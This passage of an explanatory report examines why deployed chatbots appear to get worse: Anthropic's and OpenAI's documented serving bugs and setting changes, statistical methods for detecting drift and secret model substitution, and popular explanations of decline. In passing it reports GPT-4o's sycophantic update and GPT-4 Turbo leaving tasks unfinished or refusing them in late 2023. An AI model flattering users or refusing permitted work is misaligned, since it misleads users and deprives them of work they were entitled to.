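At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks. The company told users about the new default and later made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic eventually called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it.

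The second change involved the cache. A coding agent works in many short turns, and each new prompt repeats the whole session so far, including the agent's reasoning. The servers cache their earlier calculations to avoid processing all that text again, but they delete these after a period of inactivity. Resuming a long session can therefore require a lot of computation. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme case of a user who returns after an hour to a session of 900,000 tokens. He said the next message alone would use up a significant part of that user's allowance.

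Anthropic's engineers decided to delete old reasoning just once each time a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude kept working but became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The deletions also kept changing the prompt, so it no longer matched the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

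The length limits were meant to make Opus 4.7, a new and wordy model, more concise. Claude was instructed to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the limits. Anthropic doesn't name that evaluation or report how much its scores normally vary, so 3% is only a rough measure of the harm.

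Some outside evidence fits this account. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching code before editing it toward editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Lower effort and lost reasoning could each cause these changes, and session records alone can't separate their effects. InfoQ also reports one Reddit user's claim that the length instructions remained after Anthropic said it had removed them.

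### Why the declines looked random

These faults affected different users at different times. In 2025, sticky routing could degrade one person's whole conversation while a colleague noticed nothing. The misrouting rate also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

In 2026, a programmer could trigger the reasoning bug by taking a long lunch break, but not by working straight through. People who had set their own effort level avoided the problem with the default but could still run into the reasoning bug. That bug remained for three days after the default was fixed on April 7, and the length limits arrived less than a week after the bug was fixed. To users, these separate faults looked like one long, inconsistent decline.

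Anthropic also had trouble distinguishing the first complaints from the usual variation in user feedback. It saw more negative reports online on August 29, 2025, but didn't immediately connect them to a routine traffic change made that day.

### Why internal tests missed them

Rare faults are hard to see in an average score. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right. With new questions each time, chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests and makes half of their otherwise correct answers wrong lowers the score by only 0.3 points. If it affected 16% of requests, the drop would be 6.4 points, which is easy to see, but only if the test requests go through the faulty router while the fault affects that many requests. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

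Claude's ability to recover from mistakes made the faults even harder to detect. A model can produce a stray character or a bad line of code and still reach the right final answer, which is all that many tests check. Engineers also had fewer examples to study because privacy rules limited their access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

In 2026, the reasoning bug in Claude Code got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test that started from a fresh session wouldn't trigger it. Many of Anthropic's employees were also using a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug even in some tests of public versions. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty code and the related repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

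The original tests were too narrow to catch the problem with the length limits, much as OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update didn't measure sycophancy. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and says it will more gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

### Incidents at other developers

OpenAI also made both deliberate and accidental changes. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking on January 10, 2026, because users seemed to prefer faster responses. The same update accidentally shortened Extended thinking, the option for users who want more careful answers. OpenAI deliberately shortened Standard again on February 3 and restored Extended the next day. In March, it made the smaller GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paid users who reached their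 limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had led to a larger investigation in October 2025. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports several small causes rather than a single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the company removed it. Performance also fell each time Codex ran out of room in a session and replaced the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. More sessions used compaction over time, and some summaries were made from earlier ones. A bug in the token-selection software made the model switch languages mid-answer, in one case from English to Korean, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

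Engineers found two extra newline characters in the prompts and concluded that they didn't affect performance. Recent changes to the prompts didn't explain the complaints either. During the investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off.

The investigation missed at least one fault, according to John Zachary Fitch, an outside developer. His *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a security change that OpenAI released on October 1, 2025. After the change, programs started by Codex could receive environment variables (settings such as where to find other software) that differed from those in the user's terminal. The programs fell back to other behavior without a clear error message. This happened only in release versions. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, more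 than two months after OpenAI published its findings. It isn't clear how many users the fault affected.

Heavy traffic can cause faults that do not appear in lightly loaded tests. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the Chinese developer's own report, describes garbled and repetitive output from its GLM-5 models during complex coding tasks. Engineers could reproduce the problem only after they imitated the live system and increased the load. Servers keep their calculations for earlier tokens in memory, and under heavy load the software could reuse part of that memory before an earlier request had finished writing to it. In a related bug, the model could read stored calculations before they had fully loaded. Stricter timing rules greatly reduced the errors.

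Open-source serving software has many such bugs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues collected 929 bugs from five programs for running language models in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025). More than 35% of them caused problems other than a crash, such as wrong output or a frozen program, according to the review of the study in *Beyond Microservices* (2026).

*EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 70 resolved cases of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two popular serving programs. Silent errors lower the quality of answers without an error message. About 31% came from the serving program's general logic, 26% from the way it implemented or configured a particular model, 24% from the specialized code that runs on the chips, and 19% purely from limited numerical precision.

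A bug in vLLM lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, by nearly 30%. Some of Gemma 3's attention layers should use only a sliding window of recent text, but vLLM applied that limit to every layer. The answers still looked plausible. When asked to total a sandwich order, the model calculated the price of each item correctly, but then added the wrong numbers and got $100. The same weights produced an answer of $29 in a correct program. Developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations before they found the cause.

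## Detecting degradation in a deployed system

During training, developers can monitor the loss for spikes and test copies of the model for lost plasticity. After deployment, they usually can't calculate the loss, because the correct answers arrive late or never. A hospital has each patient's record immediately but may wait months for the outcome. A programmer who pays for access to a language model sees only its replies. The available evidence determines which methods can work, and a method that detects one kind of fault can miss another completely.

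### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The population stability index (PSI), long a standard check on banks' credit-scoring models, compares how cases are spread over a set of bands:

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose a hospital's patients have become older since it trained its model:

| Age | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
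| Under 50 | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| 50 to 74 | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| 75 and over | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.130 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major change, so 0.13 is worth investigating. The result depends on how the analyst divides the data into bands.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares ages without grouping them into bands. For every possible age, it compares the share of earlier and new patients at or below that age, and takes the largest gap. Here, 80% of the earlier patients were under 75 but only 65% of the new ones, so the gap is at least 0.15. With 100 patients in each group, a gap must exceed about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 in each group the limit is 0.06, and with a million it is 0.002. The test could therefore miss this change at a small clinic and, in a system as large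 as CAN, would flag changes too small to matter.

Both methods normally examine one input at a time, so they can miss changed combinations. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are young and get a low dose, and the other half are old and get a high dose. If doctors swap the doses, the distributions of age and dose stay exactly the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect the swap because it compares whole records, using a similarity score that is near 1 for almost identical records and near 0 for very different ones:

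MMD² = average similarity among old records + average similarity among new records − 2 × average similarity between old and new records

If the average is 0.6 within each group and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.2. To test whether chance could explain that, analysts shuffle the records between the two groups many times and recalculate MMD² each time.

A model can keep performing well after a shift is detected in its data. For example, if a hospital's patients get older, a model that already predicts well for older patients won't get worse. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance hardly fell on records from later years, so alarms about the changing data would have been false. When they trained it only on adults aged 18 to 52 and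 tested it on older patients, performance clearly fell.

The correct answers can also change while the inputs stay the same. This is worse than the reverse, because comparing inputs cannot detect it. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which random errors corrupt the labels independently of the inputs.

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

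A model's outputs can also reveal problems. If a model that used to flag 10% of patients suddenly flags 20%, either the patients or the software must have changed, but the increase alone doesn't show whether the flags are correct.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, D3M, measures disagreement between models instead. The last layer of their model has a range of plausible weights rather than one fixed set, so they can draw many slightly different models from it. These mostly agree on familiar cases and disagree more on cases where the training data left the answer uncertain. D3M records the highest disagreement rate in each of many batches of normal data, and raises an alarm when the highest rate in a new batch exceeds 90% of the recorded rates.

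The table shows how often three methods detected a harmful shift from just 50 unlabeled cases, as Nguyen and colleagues report.

| Method | Heart disease records | Everyday photos | Cancer slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with a learned similarity score | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Comparing the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The tests allowed false alarms 10% of the time, so MMD's 5% on the photos is no better than guessing. Detectron, another disagreement method, did better than D3M on the heart records and the photos, but it needs the original training data and further training during monitoring. D3M's results on the heart records also varied a lot between runs.

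Other methods estimate accuracy directly. Importance weighting takes past cases with known answers and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients under 65 and 80% of older ones, and the share of older patients rises from 30% to 60%. Each older patient's record now counts double and each younger patient's counts 0.57 times, so the estimated accuracy falls from 90.5% to 86%.

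This works only if the right answer for a given input hasn't changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this assumption as common to most such methods. If a new disease lowers accuracy among older patients to 70%, true accuracy is 80%, but the estimate stays at 86%. A data fault can also make the estimate wrong. If the software starts recording missing ages as 90, the method counts those patients as old.

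Methods based on the model's confidence fail when its probabilities are no longer calibrated. In the earlier clinic example, averaging the reported probabilities would still have given 47% after the true figure had fallen to 14%. D3M also misses changes that affect only the correct answers, because the sampled models still agree as much as before. None of these estimates can replace checking some real answers.

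### Alarms based on delayed answers

When correct answers do arrive, the simplest alarm is a limit on each day's error rate, but it misses small, lasting changes. CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence over many days:

z = (today's error rate − usual error rate) / usual day-to-day standard deviation

S = previous S + z − 0.5, or 0 if that is negative

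Subtracting 0.5 each day makes S fall back toward zero while the error rate is at its usual level. Suppose that level is 10%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, which is what chance alone would produce with 900 cases a day.

| Day | Error rate | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 11% | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 12% | 2 | 5.5 |

With a threshold of 4, the alarm goes off on day 5. A rule that required a single day three standard deviations above normal would not have triggered an alarm.

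Choosing the threshold means trading false alarms against delay. These are standard approximate results when the daily figures are independent and follow a bell curve:

| Threshold | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 |
| 5 | 930 | 10 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 makes false alarms almost eight times rarer and delays detection by only four days. Waiting for the actual outcomes often adds a much longer delay. CAN predicts outcomes within 90 days, so with a threshold of 4 the alarm would come about 98 days after the fault began.

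ADWIN, another common method, keeps a window of recent results. When the averages of an older and a newer part of the window differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part and reports a change.

Small changes in the correct answers are hard to detect even with probes. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), monitoring with 2,000 probes detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time.

An alarm also needs interpretation. Davis and colleagues followed a model at Vanderbilt that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. In the last year of the study, readmissions seemed to be falling relative to the predictions. This could mean the model was becoming less accurate or the hospital was getting better at preventing readmissions. The researchers also point out that clinicians may notice a failing tool before monitoring detects the problem, so their complaints are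 worth collecting.

### Repeating a fixed test on a language model

For a language model, developers can write questions with known answers and run them on every version. The difficulty is having enough questions. The number needed per version to detect a change in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. It assumes that each version gets its own independent questions. For a model that normally gets 70% right, the formula gives:

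| Fault | Questions per version |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls by 3 points on all requests | 3,760 |
| Accuracy falls by 30 points on 0.8% of requests | 570,000 |
| Accuracy falls by 30 points on 16% of requests | 1,500 |
| Accuracy falls by 30 points, and all test questions go to the faulty server | 40 |

The shares of 0.8% and 16% come from Anthropic's routing fault, at its start and at its peak. No practical benchmark has 570,000 questions, but testing each type of server separately would need only about 40 per type.

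Asking both versions the same questions also helps, because hard questions then lower both scores equally. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares only the questions that exactly one version gets right. Suppose there are 100 such questions out of 1,000, with 60 new mistakes and 40 new successes. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that bad would happen only about 3% of the time, so the 2-point drop is probably real. An analyst who compared only the two averages couldn't tell whether the drop was real, because with accuracy near 50%, the difference would have a standard error of 2.2 points.

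A model's answers can also change when the model hasn't degraded. Kübler and colleagues reran the same 8-billion-weight Llama model on about 25,000 questions, and 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. With different chips or serving software, up to 2.8% switched, but the test correctly found no significant loss. It detected a real drop of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-weight model after the researchers stored part of its working memory in 8 bits. They also found that nearly half of one benchmark's questions never changed score over ten runs with some added randomness. Dropping these questions would let repeated testing use much less computation while keeping most of the questions whose answers change when a model degrades.

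Asking each question several times also reduces noise. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), the smallest difference that a 198-question test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points to 7.5 if each model answers every question ten times instead of once.

Published comparisons often ignore statistical uncertainty. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models weren't statistically significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Understating the standard error by half makes a test appear as precise as one with four times as many questions.

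### Canary releases

In a canary release, a developer gives a new version to a small, randomly chosen group of users while everyone else keeps the old one. Both groups use the system at the same time, so a holiday or a news event affects them equally. If the new version performs worse, the developer can withdraw it before most people encounter it.

Live traffic can supply far more cases than any benchmark, but it usually comes without correct answers to check against. Developers therefore compare signals such as complaints, repeated requests or abandoned tasks between groups of conversations. Detecting a rise in the complaint rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 conversations in each group. The comparison can mislead if the signal is a poor measure of quality. In OpenAI's A/B test, for example, users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

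### Checking whether an interface still serves the same model

Outside users can also run fixed tests, but the cost adds up. One public project that tested five language models four times a day ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Newer methods are much cheaper because they only check whether the replies have changed, without measuring their quality.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and request one token of output. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The researchers average these over several requests and compare the averages with earlier ones. They then shuffle the old and new requests, as in the MMD test, to check whether chance could explain the difference.

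The researchers tested this method on slightly altered versions of five open models, and it distinguished them from the originals with an AUROC of 0.915. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older, less accurate tests. In over four months of monitoring 189 live interfaces, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, but no provider confirmed any. The method needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the interfaces they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

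A newer method needs only the text of the reply. For some prompts, two first tokens are almost tied, and tiny numerical differences make the reply alternate between them even at a temperature of zero. A small change to the weights can break the tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing. If both tokens are equally likely, three replies to one prompt will start with the same token a quarter of the time even when the model hasn't changed. The probability of this happening by chance on all of five separate prompts is about 0.1%.

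Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, tested this method with five prompts and three replies to each. It reached an AUROC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while the best older text-only test cost $67 and reached 0.88. The researchers detected eight lasting changes across 53 live interfaces in 23 days. The provider Together AI had announced one of these changes, which redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a different model.

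Both methods compare a service with its own past, so they can't show whether it was serving the advertised model at the start. If the model's weights are public, an auditor can run a trusted copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares each reply from the service with many replies from the copy. Its test detected a more heavily compressed version of Gemma better than tests based on MMD or the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic.

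Honest providers complicate this because they use different temperatures, system prompts and other settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) calibrated the rank-based test on a range of legitimate settings, and with 200 requests it no longer detected a provider that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. API-TAIL's own method runs in three steps:

1. The auditor uses the trusted copy to calculate how surprising each reply is, in standard deviations from what the model would normally write.
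2. The auditor adjusts the assumed temperature until the average is zero, which removes most effects of honest settings.
3. The auditor counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and compares the count with results from legitimate settings.

This method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests, using 200 requests costing less than $0.16. False alarms stayed below 7% for all 26 honest services. In one test, the method never detected the substitute, which was the previous Qwen model of the same size from the developer's own platform. A provider that secretly substitutes a model closely related to the advertised one could still go unnoticed.

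### Early warnings of model collapse

A developer has already paid to train a new model by the time it shows signs of collapse. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) try to detect generated text in a training set before training. They measure the variety of its vocabulary, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Generated text tends to have a less varied vocabulary and fewer rare phrases, and the models tend to disagree less about it.

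SynthSentry combines three measures into the Mahalanobis distance from known human text. If the measures were unrelated and differed from normal by 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations, the distance would be √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The full formula also adjusts for measures that tend to rise and fall together.

The false-alarm rate depended heavily on which documents the researchers used to set the alarm threshold. When they aimed for a 5% rate using the same 15 documents that defined normal text, the alarm flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents. When they used a separate set of 100 documents, the rate was between 4% and 7% in every subject.

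The evidence that SynthSentry detects contamination is thin. In the main test, which used repetitive text written by hand, vocabulary alone ranked the contaminated sets slightly better than the combined score did. The researchers didn't test text from several generations of models, so the tool may detect AI writing without indicating a risk of collapse. Removing suspicious text didn't improve a model trained on the rest, because the contamination hadn't harmed the model. Removing too much also deleted useful facts. Without a graphics chip, the three-model comparison is slow, taking at least 3,700 processor-hours per billion tokens.

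*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* estimates how likely a planned series of retraining rounds is to lose a rare group. The researchers train many models for one generation each, on data with different numbers of rare examples, and measure how many rare examples each model produces. They then chain these results to calculate the risk over several rounds. Suppose a healthy model has a 10% chance of producing a depleted successor, and a depleted one has a 20% chance of producing a healthy successor. Starting from a healthy model, the risk of depletion is 10% after one round, 17% after two and 29% after six.

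The real method tracks exact counts instead of two states. For nine of ten types of small model, its predictions of the risk after six rounds were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, a standard diffusion sampler called DDIM, the average error was 16.4 points. DDIM's outputs drifted further from the real data with each round, and this couldn't be detected from the results of a single generation.

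An experiment with small images of clothing also shows why developers should monitor more than the number of outputs in each category. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the images as bags, close to the original share, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. Noise added to the generated images between rounds had made some shirts look like bags and some bags look less typical, so a count of bags would not have revealed the loss. These models trained on only 128 examples at a time, and the method is still far from forecasting what a language model will forget.

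### Isolating the cause

An alarm shows that something changed but rarely what. The most reliable way to find out is to replay the same requests while changing one component at a time. Suppose a chatbot's score on 5,000 saved requests falls from 80% to 71% after an update, and its developer tries these combinations:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything old | 80% |
| Everything new | 71% |
| New, but with the old weights | 72% |
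| New, but with the old serving software | 71% |
| New, but with the old system prompt | 79% |

The new prompt is the most likely cause of the drop, so the developer should then add it to the old system. If the score falls to about 72%, the prompt causes the drop by itself. If the score stays at 80%, the prompt lowers it only in combination with another new component, such as the new weights. Testing in both directions matters because faults can interact, as when Anthropic removed a workaround that had also been hiding another bug.

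Kübler and colleagues measured a large drop in a compressed model's score that probably came mostly from a bug in the serving program, not from the compression. The 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 57% before they compressed it to 4 bits and 18% after. When they ran some of the questions on the same compressed weights in a different serving program, the drop was much smaller.

A hospital can check whether its system has changed by running last year's saved records through today's version. If the predictions differ from last year's, the software or the weights have changed. If they match, the hospital should check whether its patients, record-keeping or outcomes have changed. It can then hold the patient group fixed. Vanderbilt's researchers did this and traced a jump in their suicide-risk model's false alarms to its use on a broader population.

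Outside users can't swap a provider's components. As *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out, replies alone can show that a service no longer behaves as advertised, but not which component changed or whether the provider changed it on purpose. Users can still save the exact prompts, settings and dates of bad answers so that the developer can rerun the prompts.

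## Popular explanations compared with the documented causes

Users who notice that a chatbot has gotten worse can seldom find out why. Many settle on an explanation anyway, and some of the popular ones are partly right. The explanations can be tested because they differ on when quality should fall and whether a new conversation should restore it.

### "The company weakened it to save money"

Companies are often accused of launching a strong model, then quietly replacing it with a cheaper one or reducing how much reasoning it does. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a user says that tasks which used to take time to process suddenly began finishing almost instantly, with much worse results. The user mentions reports that requests for GPT-5.6 Sol were going to a smaller model, but admits they can't check this.

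If the accusation is right, we would expect quality to fall without an announcement and the company to use less computing power per answer. Quality might also be lowest at busy times of day.

The best case for the popular explanation is Claude Code in spring 2026. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. The company had suffered outages and tightened its usage limits at peak hours. OpenAI's revenue chief also claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough capacity, though a competitor isn't a neutral source.

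Anthropic did lower Claude Code's default reasoning effort that March. It mainly wanted to shorten delays, but it also acknowledges that lower effort made users' allowances last longer, which means Claude Code used less computing power. Anthropic had announced the change, but many users complained that the company hadn't highlighted it. Nolan reports that some paying users of related products couldn't change the setting.

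Lower default effort doesn't explain every complaint. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that Claude Code was sloppy and repeated mistakes even with effort at the maximum. The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning could have caused these problems. When Stella Laurenzo published her analysis of Claude's shallower reasoning, Anthropic's Boris Cherny replied that she had probably misread some of the data, because a display change had hidden the full reasoning from users. Anthropic later confirmed that the bug had deleted reasoning in some sessions, so his reply was incomplete.

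Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for changes over time in one fixed version of GPT-4o. They sent it the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025. The average score was 0.63 out of 1 and did not rise or fall significantly over the three months. About 20% of the variance followed daily and weekly rhythms, which together moved the score by up to 0.14.

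Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that companies may save computing power at busy times, for example by sending some requests to compressed copies of a model. They have no direct evidence that OpenAI does this. They also tested only one problem, and a search across many possible rhythms can find some by chance, even with a significance threshold. The result justifies testing more problems but does not prove that chatbots get worse at busy times.

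Companies also change models without renaming them. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an update meant to make the model more reliable with facts and its answers more focused. A user who preferred longer answers and missed the announcement might well suspect that OpenAI had secretly downgraded the model.

Companies do trade quality for speed and lower cost, and users don't always notice when companies announce these changes. None of the investigations that Anthropic and OpenAI have published found a secret switch to a weaker model, but the companies were investigating themselves.

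### What changed in GPT-4 in 2023

People were already making the same accusation in 2023, when a study seemed to confirm it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on several tasks.

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites, when asked to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
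| Telling primes from composites, without that request | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as given | 52% | 10% |
| Writing code that runs once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answering multi-step questions as part of an agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

Most of the drop on prime numbers occurred because the June version did not follow the request to reason. Its average answer was 4 characters long, down from 638. Without the request, the gap between the versions was 9 points instead of 33.

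*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes a model's capability from its behavior. Capability is what the model can do with a suitable prompt, and behavior is what it does with a particular one. Fine-tuning can change behavior a lot while leaving capability mostly intact.

The reply addressed the study's first version, which tested only prime numbers. A model that always answers "composite" scores zero on that test, even if little else about it has changed. The first version therefore reported a fall from about 97% to under 3%, which Fortune (2024) repeated. Narayanan and Kapoor then tested 500 composite numbers with no small factors. The March model almost always called them prime and the June model almost always called them composite, so both were mostly guessing.

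The table shows results from the revised study, which added 500 composites. These were chosen at random, so many had an easy factor such as 2 or 5, which the March version could often find. So it had a real advantage on easy numbers, even if it was guessing on hard ones.

The code results support the reply more clearly. The June version surrounded its programs with formatting marks, which made them fail when run directly. With the marks removed, more of its programs were correct than in March. The score on multi-step questions, by contrast, understated the March version's ability, because that version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a format that the agent's software couldn't read.

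The study therefore shows a large change in behavior but doesn't establish that GPT-4 lost capability. It doesn't support the money-saving theory either. Zaharia confirmed that he and his coauthors weren't suggesting it, and GPT-4's code answers got about 20% longer, which would have made them more expensive to produce. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the change was still a real problem for anyone whose prompts stopped working, and note that software built on GPT-4 could break.

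### "It picked up bad habits from its users"

This idea comes largely from the case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Users set out to provoke it, and Microsoft took it offline within a day because it was posting racist and other offensive messages. Some of these came from a command that made Tay repeat whatever a user wrote, which requires no learning. It is unclear how much of the rest Tay had learned from its conversations.

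Conversations don't change the weights of today's chatbots. If they did, rude or careless users would gradually make the chatbots worse for everyone, without any new release.

Users can still influence a later version. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update came partly from rewarding answers that users had rated highly, and Cursor trains on users' reactions several times a day. In these cases the unwanted behavior appears with a new version, and the developer can remove it by restoring the old one.

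A chatbot with a memory feature can also repeat a behavior from one conversation to the next. For example, a user who once asked for very short answers may still get them months later because the software saved the request. The saved request doesn't affect other users, and deleting it should fix the problem.

### "AI inbreeding has made chatbots dumber"

According to a popular explanation of model collapse, the web has filled with AI-written text, new models train on it, and each generation is therefore worse than the last.

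New web pages can't affect a model that has finished training, so they can't make a chatbot worse from one day to the next. Any damage would have to come with a new model, and the timing of most complaints therefore rules out this explanation.

There is no good evidence that AI text on the web has made any chatbot worse overall. If it were causing model collapse, newer models should recall fewer rare facts than older ones, but they recall more. Where their answers have become less varied, fine-tuning is the more likely cause.

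### "It slows down in December because people do"

In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 was leaving tasks unfinished or refusing them. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said it hadn't updated the model since November 11, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled*. Users were left looking for a cause other than a new version.

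One theory, which became known as the winter break hypothesis, was that ChatGPT might produce less work in December because it had learned from human writing that people tend to get less done then. ChatGPT's system prompt includes the date, which could trigger this pattern.

The developer Rob Lynch tested the idea by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with either a May or a December date. The December answers were 5% shorter, as Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reports, and Lynch called the difference statistically significant. TechSpot mentions one successful replication, but other attempts failed:

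- Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, found no significant difference. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, he objected that Lynch's statistical test assumes lengths that follow a bell curve, which these did not.
- Another attempt missed statistical significance, with a p-value of about 0.089, as BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* reports.

Arawjo's objection to the test matters less in a large sample, because averages of many answers roughly follow a bell curve even when single answers don't. His failure to find the effect is stronger evidence against it. He also argued that the difference was too small for users to notice, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*. That seems right, since a 5% cut would shorten a 40-line program by two lines, and users were complaining that whole sections were missing.

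Later research showed that the date in a prompt affects a model's answers. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024 and changed nothing else. Accuracy on the best and worst dates differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on math. These gaps overstate the usual effect because they compare the extremes of 366 dates, but the setup was fully deterministic, so only the date could have caused them.

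They found no seasonal pattern in the multiple-choice results. The typical correlation between accuracy and the time of year was 0.02. That test could miss a dip confined to December, but a second test makes a dip shared across models unlikely. On any given date, two models were both above or both below their own yearly averages 51% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If every model had done worse than usual throughout December, the figure would have been about 54%.

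These tests measured accuracy, not length or effort. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) measured length in six open models. When a model answered the same question under two ordinary dates from 2024 to 2026, the lengths of its answers differed by an average of 5% to 27%, depending on the model. Many of these differences would cancel out in an overall average, but they show that a date can change the length of an answer even when it has no connection to holidays.

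OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo on January 25, 2024, and announced it in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024). The company said the new version was meant to reduce "laziness", as quoted by CIO Dive. OpenAI thus treated the problem as real but didn't give its cause in the announcement. The winter break hypothesis remains unproven, and later evidence has made it less likely.

### "It gets tired in long conversations"

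Many users find that a chatbot starts a conversation well, then forgets instructions, repeats itself and makes careless mistakes. By then the prompt has changed, because it contains the whole conversation. The weights are the same for the thousandth message as for the first, and waiting doesn't change them, so the chatbot isn't tired in the sense of getting worse with work and recovering with rest.

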